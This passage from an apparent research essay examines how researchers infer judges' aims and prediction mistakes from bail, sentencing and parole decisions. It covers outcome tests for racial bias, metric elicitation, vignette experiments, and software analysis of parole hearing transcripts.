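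They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. That length depends on the programming language, and they concede that someone could design a language in which the realistic account was shortest. Their argument therefore covers only "reasonable" languages, which nobody has defined precisely. The argument is still convincing, because a language designed to favour the realistic account would already contain the answer.

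Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires assumptions about which aims and errors are plausible, and that observation alone can't supply these. People make such assumptions all the time, and often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Researchers who study bail can also see whether released defendants came to court, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can't. With that information, they can detect some kinds of error using fairly modest assumptions.

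### An assumption that makes error testable

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out which assumptions are enough to tell a different aim from a mistaken belief. Rambachan tests whether any weighting of the two errors, combined with any private information, would make the judge's decisions the best possible for someone with accurate beliefs about risk. If no combination would, Rambachan concludes that the judge is making systematic prediction mistakes.

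The researcher first divides the recorded facts about defendants into two sets. Facts in the first set may affect the judge's payoff. If age is in this set, for example, the judge may consider it worse to jail a 19-year-old needlessly than a 40-year-old. Facts in the second set may affect only the judge's beliefs about risk. Placing a fact in the second set is called an exclusion restriction.

Among defendants who share the same payoff facts, the judge should then have a single threshold. Everyone released has a risk at or below it, given what the judge knows, so the average risk in any group of released people is at or below it too. Everyone detained has a risk at or above it, and so does any group of them on average. If $g$ stands for groups with different records but the same payoff facts, this means

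$$\max_g\,(\text{failure rate of those released in } g)\;\le\;\min_g\,(\text{failure rate of those detained in } g).$$

If some group of released people misses court more often than some group of detained people would have, the judge has ranked defendants in the wrong order.

The right side is unknown because of the selective labels problem, but the quasi-random assignment of judges limits how high it can be. Suppose lenient judges release 92% of defendants who have never missed a court date, and 5% of the whole group are released and then miss court. Even if the 8% they detain would all have missed court, no more than 13% of the group would miss court if everyone were released. A stricter judge who sees similar defendants releases 70%, and 3% of the group are released and then miss court. So at most 10% of the group, or a third of those detained, were detained by this judge and would have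 missed court.

Suppose the same judge also releases some people who have missed several court dates, and 45% of them miss another. Releasing them implies a threshold of at least 45%, but detaining people in the first group implies one of at most 33%, so no single threshold fits both decisions. The judge could have had fewer missed court dates with the same number of people in jail by detaining more of the second group and fewer of the first.

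Rambachan proves that both assumptions are necessary. If past missed dates may enter the payoff, the judge could have a threshold of 33% for people with clean records and 45% for people with bad ones. The data can't rule this out, though it would be odd to go easier on people for having missed court before. If every recorded fact may enter the payoff, each group can have its own threshold, and the researcher can justify any pattern of release in which the detained could be at least as risky as the released. Without the limit on missing outcomes, the researcher can justify any pattern by supposing that everyone in jail would have missed court and that the judge knew it.

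Even with both assumptions, the test detects only errors that put defendants in the wrong order of risk. The judge who halves every risk would pass, because halving doesn't change the order, and would look like someone with accurate beliefs and a threshold of 50%. So the method can show that some judges are mistaken, but it can't establish the aims of a judge who passes.

### Judges in New York City

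Rambachan applied the test to the records that Kleinberg and colleagues had used. They had pooled the judges, which in Rambachan's view meant assuming that all judges had the same payoffs and equally good private information, and that their payoffs didn't depend on who the defendant was. The test examines each judge separately and doesn't make those assumptions. It covers the 25 busiest judges, who each heard at least 5,000 cases involving Black or white defendants, for a total of 243,118 cases.

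Even that many cases are too few to compare every kind of defendant. Reducing the recorded facts to yes-or-no answers still leaves 134,062 combinations, with about four cases in each across all the city's judges. Rambachan therefore sorted defendants into ten bands of predicted risk, using a model trained on people whom other judges had released. The test is whether people released from the riskier five bands missed court more often than people detained from the safer five could have if released.

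| Facts that may affect the judge's payoff | Judges whose decisions no such payoff can justify |
|---|---|
| None | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Race | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Race and age | 20% (5 of 25) |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% (8 of 25) |

These are minimum figures, because Rambachan allowed for some of the 25 judges failing by chance. Without that allowance, about half fail. The rise to 32% in the last row probably comes from chance or from the different way of grouping cases, since letting a judge have more aims can only make decisions easier to justify. Rambachan (2024), the published version, gives the result as at least 20% of judges, though strictly it applies only to the 25 busiest.

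Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, checked whether the judges might have been predicting a different outcome. At least 64% of the judges failed the test when either a missed court date or a new arrest counted as a bad outcome, and at least 20% failed when missed dates, nonviolent arrests and violent arrests were treated as separate outcomes. A concern about crime therefore doesn't explain why these judges failed.

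They also estimated how common the mistakes were among judges who failed the test when it made no allowance for chance. When the payoff included race and age, a researcher would have to set aside at least 31% of the typical judge's decisions to make the rest consistent with one another.

### What the judges get wrong

The exclusion restriction also shows the direction of the mistakes. Suppose that, among defendants of the same race and age group, a judge acts as if the threshold were 20% for people with light records and 50% for people with heavy ones. The judge's values can't explain the difference, because by assumption they don't depend on the record, so the judge must be overestimating the risk of people with light records relative to those with heavy ones. The thresholds are odds of 1 to 4 and 1 to 1, so whatever the judge's real cost ratio is, the judge believes the ratio of the heavy-record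 group's odds to the light-record group's is a quarter of its true size. For example, if the true risks were 20% and 80%, the judge might believe they were 33% and 67%.

Wherever the data were clear enough to show the direction of the errors, Rambachan found that judges treated the safest and riskiest tenths of defendants as more alike than they were. He calls this underreaction. Every judge's largest misranking involved people in the two safest or two riskiest bands. When Rambachan and Ludwig looked only at the middle of the risk range, no judge failed the test. The judges might be good at ordinary cases, but mistakes are also harder to detect among people with similar risks.

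These findings suggest replacing judges only where they make mistakes. Rambachan simulated this, scoring each policy by a weighted sum of missed court dates and needless detentions. Because some outcomes are missing, each policy has a range of possible scores, and Rambachan compared the worst ones. Letting an algorithm decide only the cases at the extremes never made the worst score worse, whatever the weights, and improved it by up to 20%.

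Letting the algorithm decide everything could lower the worst case by up to 25%. For the judges who had failed the test, full automation brought no gain or a loss when a harmful release counted between about 1.25 and 3.3 times as much as a needless detention. At those weights, the algorithm released about as many people as the judges did. Rambachan suggests that the judges' values were close to the policymaker's at those weights, and that in the middle of the range the judges had useful information that the algorithm lacked. A lower worst case means only that the data can't rule out harm from full automation, not that harm is likely. The cases predate New York's change to its bail law.

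### If age or remorse counts

Allowing for mercy toward the young barely changes the New York result. With race already in the payoff, adding age reduces the number of judges who fail from six to five. Rambachan divided defendants only into those over 25 and the rest, so a judge whose mercy declined gradually with age might still look mistaken. But the small change is fairly good evidence that mercy for the young doesn't explain most of the misranking, and it agrees with the study of bail overrides that compared judges with an algorithm within age groups.

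Remorse is a harder case because the records don't contain it. Rambachan's method lets unrecorded facts affect what a judge believes, but not what the judge values. Suppose a sentencing judge knows every offender's true chance of reoffending, gives probation to the remorseful and sends the rest to prison.

| | Remorseful, on probation | Not remorseful, in prison |
|---|---|---|
| Light record | 8% would reoffend | 12% would reoffend |
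| Heavy record | 45% would reoffend | 55% would reoffend |

A researcher who can't see remorse would notice that 45% of the people on probation with heavy records reoffend. If the limit on missing outcomes showed that at most 30% of the prisoners with light records would have reoffended on probation, the judge would fail the test despite having made no prediction mistakes. If a clerk had recorded remorse, the researcher could have included it among the payoff facts and compared remorseful offenders only with each other, and the apparent mistake would have disappeared.

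Rambachan and Ludwig raise a similar worry about family circumstances, which judges may learn about in court. They say such a fact would threaten their conclusions if it made a defendant more likely to miss court and also made detention seem more harmful. The problem seems to extend to facts that lower risk. In the table, remorse makes offenders less likely to reoffend, but the judge still fails because the reason for mercy has little to do with the large difference in risk between light and heavy records.

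The researchers say they are testing a joint hypothesis, so a judge who fails the test either mispredicts risk or has an aim that they excluded. At bail, New York's flight-risk rule can justify the exclusion. A judge who fails is then either making mistakes or pursuing an aim that the law doesn't allow, and a court might want to correct both. At sentencing, where remorse and desert are legitimate aims, the same result would be very little evidence of error.

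### Outcome tests for racial bias

Researchers face the same difficulty when they ask whether judges are biased against a racial group. The economist Gary Becker, who proposed what is now called an outcome test, reasoned that people who discriminate must be willing to give up profit to do so. If a bank makes more profit on its loans to Black borrowers than to white borrowers, it is probably turning down Black applicants whose loans would have been profitable. Similarly, if a judge holds Black defendants to a stricter standard, the riskiest Black defendants the judge releases should be safer than the riskiest white defendants the judge releases.

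The simplest version compares averages for everyone who was released, which can mislead. Suppose a judge releases defendants of any race whose risk is at most 30%. Half the white defendants released have a risk of 5% and half have a risk of 29%, while half the Black defendants released have a risk of 19% and half have a risk of 29%. The averages are 17% and 24%, so the judge seems harder on white defendants, although the standard is the same. *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) discusses this problem. Infra-marginal cases, which were never close to the threshold, affect the average but contain no information about where the threshold is.

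In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang used the quasi-random assignment of judges in Miami and Philadelphia to study only marginal defendants, whom some judges would release and others wouldn't. Suppose that moving white defendants from strict to lenient judges raises the share released by 10 percentage points and the share rearrested by 2.5 points. The extra people released are the marginal defendants, and their rearrest rate must be about 25%. This calculation assumes that the judges rank defendants in roughly the same order and differ mainly in leniency, which is doubtful if they differ as much as the magistrates in Harris County do.

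In the May 2017 working paper, release raised the rearrest rate of marginal white defendants by 24.6 percentage points and that of marginal Black defendants by 4.9 points. The gap of 19.8 points, calculated before rounding, suggests that judges required Black defendants to pose much less risk before releasing them. A comparison of averages would, if anything, have suggested bias against white defendants.

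The researchers then asked whether judges valued Black defendants' freedom less or overestimated their risk, and they favour the second explanation. The bias appeared among both white and Black judges, but it was smaller among full-time judges and experienced part-time ones, who should be less likely to rely on stereotypes. The researchers also found no bias against Hispanic defendants, who, unlike Black defendants, weren't much overrepresented among the people at highest risk. A stereotype based on a group's highest-risk members would produce bias against Black defendants but not Hispanic ones.

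This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The estimates for white and Black judges were very imprecise, and judges of both races could share the same preference. Experience might also change what judges value, or the harshest judges might leave sooner.

### When judges have other aims

Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2023), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, argue that even perfect knowledge of the marginal cases may not reveal bias. In their model, a judge releases a defendant whose true risk is no higher than

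$$\tau = d + e + f,$$

where $d$ is what the judge thinks detention would cost, $e$ is the amount by which the judge underestimates the risk, and $f$ is any extra liking for releasing this kind of person. The marginal test works if $\tau$ depends only on the judge, the defendant's race and other facts that the researcher has recorded. It can fail if $\tau$ also depends on something that only the judge sees.

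Suppose a judge is reluctant to separate parents from their children, and the researcher has no data on children. The judge's threshold for detaining any defendant is a 20% risk of missing court, plus 5 percentage points for each child. Defendants with more children are also less likely to miss court.

| Children | Judge's threshold | Risk of white defendants | Risk of Black defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
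| 1 | 25% | 45% | 35% |
| 2 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | 35% | 35% | 25% |
| 4 | 40% | 30% | 20% |

The judge releases white defendants with at least three children and Black defendants with at least two. The marginal white defendant has a risk of 35% and the marginal Black defendant a risk of 30%, so the test indicates bias against Black defendants, even though race plays no part in the judge's rule. The test would give the same result even if white and Black defendants had the same number of children on average.

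The test can also miss real bias. If the two risk columns were swapped and the judge set the threshold 10 points lower for Black defendants with the same number of children, the marginal defendant of each race would have a risk of 30%, and the test would detect no bias. Canay and his co-authors prove that the test can even indicate bias against the wrong group.

To rely on the test at bail, a researcher would have to rule out any effect on the threshold from unrecorded facts such as a defendant's job, family, disability or manner of speaking. If the threshold doesn't depend on such facts, marginal defendants should get riskier as judges get more lenient. A researcher can check for this pattern, but finding it doesn't prove that the threshold is unaffected. Even when the test is valid, it measures only the total racial gap in $\tau$, not how much of the gap comes from dislike, from mistaken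 beliefs or from other aims.

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang responded in 2020 with a correction that changed their definition of bias. They now call a judge biased if the threshold is higher for the marginal white defendant than for the marginal Black defendant. This makes the test valid by definition, but the two defendants may differ in ways other than race. The judge in the table, for example, would count as biased against Black defendants because the marginal white defendant has three children and the marginal Black defendant has two.

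### Hull's reply

In *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, Hull (2021) defends the marginal test against an earlier version of this critique. Hull calls a judge's decisions racially biased if they could not have come from applying one threshold for everybody to accurate predictions, even if those predictions used race and any other information. A difference in risk between marginal white and marginal Black defendants is enough to show bias in this sense, and the researcher doesn't have to know what the judge knew.

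Hull objects that the definition in Canay et al. depends on listing everything the judge might have considered. A judge might forget to ask some useful questions, but predict accurately from the answers to the others and apply one threshold to everyone. This judge's threshold seems to shift from case to case when measured against the full information, so Canay et al. would call the marginal test uninformative. The judge passes under Hull's definition, which seems the right result.

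Hull also uses the check on whether marginal defendants get riskier as a judge releases more people, and combines it with the test.

| | Marginal defendants of both races equally risky | Marginal defendants of one race riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at the margin rises as the judge releases more people | As if predicting accurately with one threshold | As if predicting accurately with a different threshold for each race |
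| Risk at the margin doesn't rise | Mistaken beliefs or another aim | Mistaken beliefs or another aim |

The words "as if" matter because judges with different aims can make the same decisions. The judge who cares about children, in the top right-hand cell, makes exactly the same decisions as a judge who ignores children and releases white defendants with risks up to 35% and Black defendants with risks up to 30%. Canay and his co-authors would call the first judge unbiased and the second biased, but Hull's test cannot distinguish them.

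Beliefs cause the same problem. Suppose the average risk in each racial group is 20%, and a judge estimates an individual's risk by averaging the group figure with an impression $s$ formed in court. One judge knows the true averages but releases Black defendants only if their estimated risk is at most 20%, compared with 25% for white defendants. Another uses a 25% limit for everyone but wrongly believes that the average for Black defendants is 30%. The first releases a Black defendant if $(20+s)/2 \le 20$ and the second if $(30+s)/2 \le 25$. Both conditions require $s$ to be at most 20%, so the two judges always make the same decisions. Hull accepts that the test can't separate them.

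Hull's approach is probably more useful to a court that wants to know whether its judges are keeping to a narrow task such as predicting flight. A failure shows that something is wrong, and better risk information might help. The critique matters more for learning what judges value, because it would be a serious mistake to call a judge racially biased if the judge was actually acting out of concern for children.

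Passing the test doesn't show that a judge treats people equally, either. Hull describes a study of traffic stops in Texas in which state troopers searched minority drivers more often but were equally likely to find contraband on marginal drivers of each race. They seem to have chosen whom to search almost at random within each group. In their study of New York judges, Arnold and colleagues found evidence of both racial bias and accurate use of group differences in risk. An outcome test would detect only the bias, so they warn that passing one can't rule out a violation of US anti-discrimination law.

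## What can be learned by asking judges or reading their reasons?

Decisions alone often can't show whether a judge has an unusual aim or a mistaken belief. Researchers might be able to tell the two apart by asking judges how they weigh needless detentions against harmful releases. They can ask judges for a number, for choices between options, or for the sentences they would give in made-up cases. They can also read the reasons officials give for real decisions.

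### Asking for a ratio

In 2005, Philadelphia's probation and parole department asked researchers to forecast which of the people it supervised would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. Most of its officers had 150 to 200 people each, and the department wanted to concentrate on the most dangerous. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) describes how the researchers built the forecast.

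The researchers first asked the department's administrators how bad each kind of error would be. The administrators thought that missing a future murderer would be very harmful. They worried much less about wrongly flagging someone, since that person would only get closer supervision and more services. When pressed for a number, they roughly agreed that a false negative was ten times as bad as a false positive.

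By the earlier formula, a ratio of 10 to 1 gives a threshold of 1/(1+10), or about 9.1%. Of eleven people with this risk, we would expect one to face a murder charge and ten not to. Flagging all eleven produces ten false positives, and flagging nobody produces one false negative, which is equally bad at this ratio. If the risk is any higher, flagging is better.

Berk and colleagues used a random forest, in which hundreds of decision trees vote on each case. Rather than apply this threshold directly, they trained each tree on a sample with a much higher share of murder cases than the real population. This made the trees more likely to predict murder. They adjusted the samples until the forest made about ten false positives for each false negative. The final counts were 1,764 and 185.

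In *The use of cost information when defining critical values* (2009), the statistician Paul Seed objected that this misuses the ratio, because how much worse one error is than another doesn't determine how many of each there should be. When Berk and colleagues tested the forest on about 33,000 new cases, it flagged 2,340 people, of whom 147 (6.3%) faced murder charges. The flagged group as a whole was therefore below the 9.1% threshold that applies if a false negative is ten times as bad as a false positive. With that weighting, the forest's errors were as bad as 4,173 false positives, while flagging nobody would have been as bad as about 3,500. The flags are worth having only if a false negative is at least 15 times as bad as a false positive.

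The department may still have been right to use the forecast. Fewer than half of Philadelphia's murders seemed to result in an arrest, so some of the "false positives" may have killed someone without being charged. The administrators also expected flagged people to commit other serious crimes. But then 10 to 1 was not quite the right ratio for a model that predicted only murder charges.

The administrators don't seem to have been strongly committed to the exact ratio. Berk and colleagues tried ratios from 7 to 12, which correspond to thresholds from 12.5% down to 7.7%, and nobody in the department had misgivings about the results.

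An answer like this also applies only to the decision people had in mind when they gave it. Seed describes a false positive as someone kept in prison needlessly, but the administrators were thinking about extra supervision. They would presumably have given a lower ratio for prison. A court that used their 10 to 1 ratio for bail would be relying on an answer about supervision that came from administrators, not judges.

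### Asking for comparisons

Metric elicitation relies on the fact that people often find it easier to choose between two options than to put a number on their values. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, proposed showing someone the results of two classifiers, asking which is better, and using the answer to choose the next pair. A classifier here is any rule that sorts people into two groups, such as release and detain.

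Suppose a court has 10,000 defendants whose risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Each row below shows what would happen if the court detained everyone above a given risk.

| Detain above | Needless detentions | Harmful releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,000 | 0 |
| 12.5% | 3,828 | 78 |
| 25% | 2,813 | 313 |
| 37.5% | 1,953 | 703 |
| 50% | 1,250 | 1,250 |

A judge who would accept four needless detentions to prevent one harmful release, but has never put it that way, answers four questions:

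1. **0% or 25%?** The 25% rule avoids 2,187 needless detentions and allows 313 harmful releases, or 7 detentions avoided per release. The judge prefers 25%, so the judge's cost ratio is below 7.
2. **25% or 50%?** Moving to 50% would avoid only 1.7 needless detentions per extra harmful release. The judge stays with 25%, so the ratio is above 1.7.
3. **12.5% or 25%?** Here the 25% rule avoids 4.3 needless detentions per extra harmful release. The judge prefers it, so the ratio is below 4.3.
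4. **25% or 37.5%?** Moving to 37.5% would avoid 2.2 per extra harmful release. The judge stays with 25%, so the ratio is above 2.2.

Four answers have put the ratio between 2.2 and 4.3. The published algorithm would narrow the range less at this point, because it uses only which option the judge preferred. It would keep every threshold from 12.5% to 37.5%, then divide that range for the next round of comparisons. Each round halves the range, and five rounds reduce it to about 3 percentage points. According to *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), a round needs at most three comparisons, so five rounds need at most 15.

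This method has a big advantage over inferring the ratio from past decisions, because the judge sees the number of errors and doesn't have to estimate anyone's risk. A judge who normally underestimates every risk by half could still reveal a ratio of 3, as long as the judge believes the figures.

Later versions of the method cover fairness between groups. The person compares classifiers by their errors in each group, and the method must also find how much weight the person gives to the gap between groups. Suppose one bail rule has a gap of 10 percentage points in false positive rates, and another has a gap of 5 points but leads to the equivalent of 200 more needless detentions. A judge who prefers the second rule considers each point of the gap at least as bad as 40 needless detentions. If the judge would reject the same reduction in the gap when it meant the equivalent of 400 more needless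 detentions, each point counts as fewer than 80. More groups or more kinds of gap mean more weights to find, and so more questions.

*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to report trying any version of the method on real people. Ten people in their twenties compared systems for diagnosing cancer. Their answers implied that missing a cancer was between about 2 and 31 times as bad as a false alarm, with six of the ten between 6 and 7. Each person then compared 15 more pairs, and the estimated weights correctly predicted at least 87% of the choices for nine people and 73% for the other.

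That is encouraging, but people with quite different weights would agree about many pairs, and the study didn't compare its method with a simpler one. The study does give a reason to distrust ratios like Philadelphia's, because all ten people could say which error was worse but none could say with full confidence how much worse. I have found no study that tried the method with judges.

Laidlaw and Russell prefer to observe real decisions, partly because people may choose differently when they read about a risk than when they have experience of it (the "description-experience gap"). A judge who compares 313 harmful releases with 78 on a screen doesn't see any victims or defendants. The comparison also includes only two kinds of error, so a sentencing judge couldn't use it to express a view about remorse or desert.

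### Asking about made-up cases

In a vignette experiment, a researcher writes a case description, randomly varies one or more facts, such as whether the defendant shows remorse, and asks judges what sentence they would give. Since the versions are otherwise identical, a difference in average sentences must come from the changed facts or from chance.

Suppose a researcher asks judges to sentence a burglar described in a case file. In half the files the burglar has shown remorse by confessing and repaying the victim, and the average sentence in those cases is 18 months instead of 24. Judges may be giving shorter sentences because they think a remorseful burglar is less likely to reoffend. To test this, the researcher gives other judges the same files with an added sentence that puts the risk of reoffending at 30% in every case. If the averages are now 20 and 24 months, the discount has fallen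 from six months to four, so about two-thirds of the original discount seems to have nothing to do with risk.

The researcher can also vary the stated risk. If raising it from 30% to 40% adds 2 months to the sentence, then remorse, at 4 months, counts as much as 20 percentage points of risk. No court database could give this comparison, because in real cases remorse varies along with other facts about the offender.

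Some evidence suggests that remorse affects sentences. *On the role of parole candidates' language in parole board hearings* (Büschken, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026) cites 1992 work by Kleinke and colleagues, which found that people viewed remorseful defendants more favourably and sentenced them more leniently. It also cites research in which judges and jurors described remorse as critical to their decisions. Neither finding shows how much of the effect comes from risk and how much from desert.

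The made-up files make the judge's task too easy when they state that the burglar is sorry, because in a real case the judge has to decide whether to believe it. The sentence also doesn't send anyone to prison or get reported in a newspaper. Judges may ignore the stated risk if they think it is wrong.

Dalke and McConnell (2024), in *The Reluctant Bureaucrat*, mention experiments in which judges considering hypothetical cases showed strong anchoring, meaning that their answers shifted towards a number they had seen. The average of 24 months might therefore depend on whether the file mentions the sentence the prosecutor wanted. The difference between two versions of a file is probably more reliable than either average, because both versions contain the same anchor.

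### Reading parole hearings

Parole hearings record what officials say when they are deciding real cases. California held over 6,000 hearings in 2024 and granted parole in about one in five, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *Parole in Perspective*. By law, the board must normally release people unless they pose an unreasonable risk to public safety. The board's regulations list fifteen factors to consider, many of them vague, such as whether the crime showed "an exceptionally callous disregard for human suffering". The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2023) concluded that commissioners have too much discretion.

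At the end of each hearing, the commissioner announces the decision and explains it. Transcripts are public, but most are 100 to 150 pages long, so researchers who coded them by hand had managed at most about 750. Bell, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *The Recon Approach*, proposed using software to read all of them. The approach has two parts:

- **Reconnaissance:** the software extracts about fifty facts from each transcript, such as the crime, the years served and the date of the last disciplinary offence. Statistical models then show which facts go with release.
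- **Reconsideration:** the software flags decisions that don't fit the pattern. Suppose the board releases 90% of people who have served over 25 years, completed over 15 programmes and had no recent disciplinary offences. Someone would then take a second look at the other 10%.

A flagged decision isn't necessarily wrong, because the commissioner may have relied on something the software doesn't extract. Bell and colleagues also warn that a tool which only flagged unusual cases could entrench discrimination, so they insist on studying the overall pattern too. If the board routinely refused Black candidates, the tool wouldn't flag another refusal as unusual.

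The team used public records requests and a lawsuit to obtain 35,105 transcripts of hearings from 2007 to 2019. Access to records remains a problem. *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability* (Johnson, 2025) reports a claim in the lawsuit that California's prison department blocked records requests from researchers who wanted to test for racial bias.

*Project Recon* (Hong, 2023) analyzes these transcripts and finds that, after allowing for the facts of the case, the outcome still depended significantly on which commissioner heard it. It also finds racial disparities in the quality of candidates' lawyers and in how much of a voice candidates had at the hearing, both of which predicted the result. *Analyzing Parole Hearings with Natural Language Processing* finds that privately hired lawyers were more active in hearings than other lawyers. A commissioner is unlikely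 to give any of these as a reason for refusing parole, so studying only the stated reasons would miss them.

Software sometimes makes odd mistakes in long conversations. In one hearing, the candidate talked about both his own education and the victim's, and the software recorded the victim's. But human coders make mistakes too. Hong checked the software's apparent errors and found that in 15% to 50% of them, depending on the question, the human answer was wrong or the transcript was ambiguous.

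Newer language models can also rate how people talk. Büschken and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score, on ten-point scales, what candidates said in 1,659 hearings in Nevada and Kentucky between 2017 and 2021. They then estimated how each score related to the decision, controlling for the crime, the official risk assessment, age, race and sex.

| One point more on the scale for | Change in the chance of parole, in percentage points |
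|---|---|
| Coherence | +4.7 |
| Remorse | +3.7 |
| Regret about the candidate's own losses | +3.0 |
| Asking for forgiveness | −1.5 (could be chance) |
| Evasive answers | −1.7 |
| Distancing from the crime | −1.8 |

One step up in the official risk assessment went with a fall of 25 points, so it would take nearly seven extra points of remorse to offset it. An analyst of parole decisions would like to have this kind of relative weight, but it is a correlation and may not reflect how the board itself weighs remorse against risk. A candidate who sounds remorseful may also have a better lawyer or a better plan for life outside. The analysis controls for the official risk assessment, but the board might still take remorse as a sign that the true risk is lower, so we can't treat 3.7 points as the weight it gives remorse as a matter of desert.

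Büschken and colleagues treat regret about one's own losses, such as years away from family, as a sign that someone hasn't changed. Surprisingly, this regret raised the chance of parole almost as much as remorse did. Perhaps boards don't distinguish sharply between the two, or perhaps the model's score partly captures something else, such as emotional openness.

Five research assistants read 40 transcripts to check the model's ratings of remorse, and their majority view matched the model's rating in 39. But they only had to sort the hearings into high and low remorse, which is much easier than using a ten-point scale. They also had only the transcripts, so they couldn't judge how the candidates came across in person.

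The findings may not apply elsewhere. The estimated coefficient on remorse was about four times as large in Kentucky as in Nevada. An earlier study of 754 California hearings, also cited by Büschken and colleagues, found no significant effect of remorse, but it recorded only whether a candidate had expressed remorse, which may have been too crude a measure to detect an effect.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

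Bell and colleagues describe a man who had two parole hearings. At the first, the commissioner refused parole and said the man was disputing part of the crime. At the second, a different commissioner granted parole and said the man was not disputing it. His account had not changed. The first commissioner may have decided to refuse parole for some other reason, and then interpreted his account in a way that fitted the refusal.

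A change in California law provides broader evidence than this one case. In 2008, voters passed Marsy's Law, which lengthened the time people had to wait for another hearing after being refused parole and made the longest wait the default. It didn't change the grounds on which commissioners could refuse parole. Dalke and McConnell compared decisions from before and after the change in 11,704 hearings held from 2007 to 2010.

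The new law had no effect on how many people got parole, but the average wait doubled. Commissioners also took longer to deliberate and gave shorter explanations, with less moral language and more emphasis on official documents. They mentioned the law in a quarter of their decisions. Dalke and McConnell take this as evidence that commissioners decide largely by intuition and use reasons to justify the result.

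Their reading is plausible, though a commissioner imposing a much longer wait might actually have to consider different things. Either way, this is a problem for anyone estimating objectives from the wording of decisions. An analyst who counted moral words might conclude that commissioners cared less about blame after 2008, although they may only have become more careful about what they said.

Officials also have reasons to hide some of their aims. A New York judge who sets bail because a defendant seems dangerous has reason to cite flight risk instead, and few judges would admit to fearing bad press. Decisions can sometimes reveal aims that officials wouldn't state. The Pennsylvania magistrates whose cash bail decisions implied a higher cost ratio for Black defendants would probably not have stated such a ratio in a survey. Vignettes can also help, because if each judge reads only one version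 of a file, researchers can vary the defendant's race without asking any judge to compare Black and white defendants openly.

Neither stated nor revealed objectives are reliable enough to use alone, but they are unreliable in different ways, so it is useful to collect both. Suppose a judge's answers to a series of comparisons imply a cost ratio of 3, and so a detention threshold of 25%, but in court the judge detains people only when their true risk is at least 50%. The researcher could then ask the judge to estimate the risk of defendants in a sample of old files.

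If the judge estimates a 25% risk for defendants whose actual risk is 50%, mistaken beliefs explain the gap. If the judge correctly estimates 50%, either the judge has some other aim or the judge's answers to the comparisons don't reflect how the judge weighs errors in real cases.

The Essex County judges wrote down their predictions, which shows that collecting the estimates is feasible. Ideally, judges would make them in the courtroom, because they may see the risk differently when reading a file in an office.

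## How should a recovered objective be used, and whose should it be?

A court that has an estimate of a judge's objective could show it to the judge, who might be surprised by it. The court could also check whether the law allows that objective, and combine it with risk scores to recommend decisions. If the recommendations are for a whole court, someone has to choose among the individual judge's objective, the bench's average, the legislature's and the public's.

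### Four candidates

Three bail judges who all predict accurately could still detain defendants above different risks of missing court, say 10%, 25% and 50%. They would be treating a missed court date as 9, 3 and 1 times as bad, respectively, as detaining someone who would have appeared. The first judge would jail a defendant with a 22% risk, and the other two would release the same defendant. Recommendations based on each judge's own objective would correct mistakes about risk, but the outcome would still depend on which judge was sitting. They would also preserve motives that nobody would defend, such as the fear of blame that seems to have made some bail judges stricter after a stranger's crime.

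Using the bench's average would end the lottery, but the outcome can depend on what is averaged. The mean threshold is 28%, so the defendant with a 22% risk goes home. The mean cost ratio is 4.3, which implies a threshold of 19%, so the same defendant goes to jail. The median avoids this problem because the same judge is in the middle on both scales, with a threshold of 25% and the equivalent ratio of 3.

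Even the median can misrepresent a group of judges when they have several aims. Suppose one judge shows mercy to young offenders, another to remorseful offenders, and a third to neither. The median weights on youth and remorse are then both zero. A program using those weights would recommend no mercy for an offender who is both young and remorseful, although two of the three judges would show it.

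The legislature has the best claim to decide which aims count. New York's bail statute gives danger no weight, so a tool for a court there should leave danger out, even if a judge's decisions imply a positive weight on it. But statutes rarely specify how many needless detentions are worth accepting to avoid one missed court date. Legislators also write rules without seeing the individual cases, and a rule can be too crude for some cases, as Louisiana's parole law was for Calvin Alexander.

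The public's objective depends on how the question is asked. In Stevenson and Mayson's survey, people considered even short jail stays so harmful that hardly any detention could be justified. Yet Californians voted to remove Judge Persky over a lenient sentence and to lengthen the wait between parole hearings. The survey asked people to imagine both being jailed and being a victim, while a voter reading about a notorious crime probably imagines only being a victim.

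At bail, it seems best to take the aims from the statute and have a public body set the cost ratio openly. In sentencing, the law deliberately leaves much of the weighing to the judge, so an estimated objective is probably more useful as feedback. A judge who learns that two years of their sentences imply almost no discount for youth can decide whether they intended that.

### Copying unlawful weights

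Judges reveal some weights that they aren't allowed to have. For example, a program built on the Pennsylvania magistrates' cost ratios would require cash bail more readily for Black defendants than for white ones.

Leaving race out of the estimate doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a judge's threshold is 5 percentage points lower for Black defendants, and nothing else affects it. In one neighbourhood 80% of defendants are Black, and elsewhere 20% are. The judge's average threshold is 4 points below the threshold for white defendants in that neighbourhood and 1 point below it elsewhere. An analyst who has data on neighbourhood but not race would conclude that the judge is 3 points stricter with people from the neighbourhood. A program that copied this difference would be stricter with all defendants from the neighbourhood, including the white ones.

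A better method is to include race when estimating the weights and remove it afterwards. In the example, the estimated weight on neighbourhood would then be zero and the weight on race would be the full 5 points, so the court could delete those points and apply one threshold to everybody. This only removes bias that operates through race directly. If a magistrate is unreasonably strict with people who have no phone, and more Black defendants have no phone, the weight on phones will remain. Someone has to check which of the recovered weights the court could justify in public.

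### Keeping predictions and preferences apart

In *Algorithmic Social Engineering*, Cowgill and Stevenson (2020) argue that if reformers dislike judges' objectives and adjust the scores to change decisions, the attempt is likely to backfire. They use economic models of strategic communication, in which one person decides how much to believe another who has different aims.

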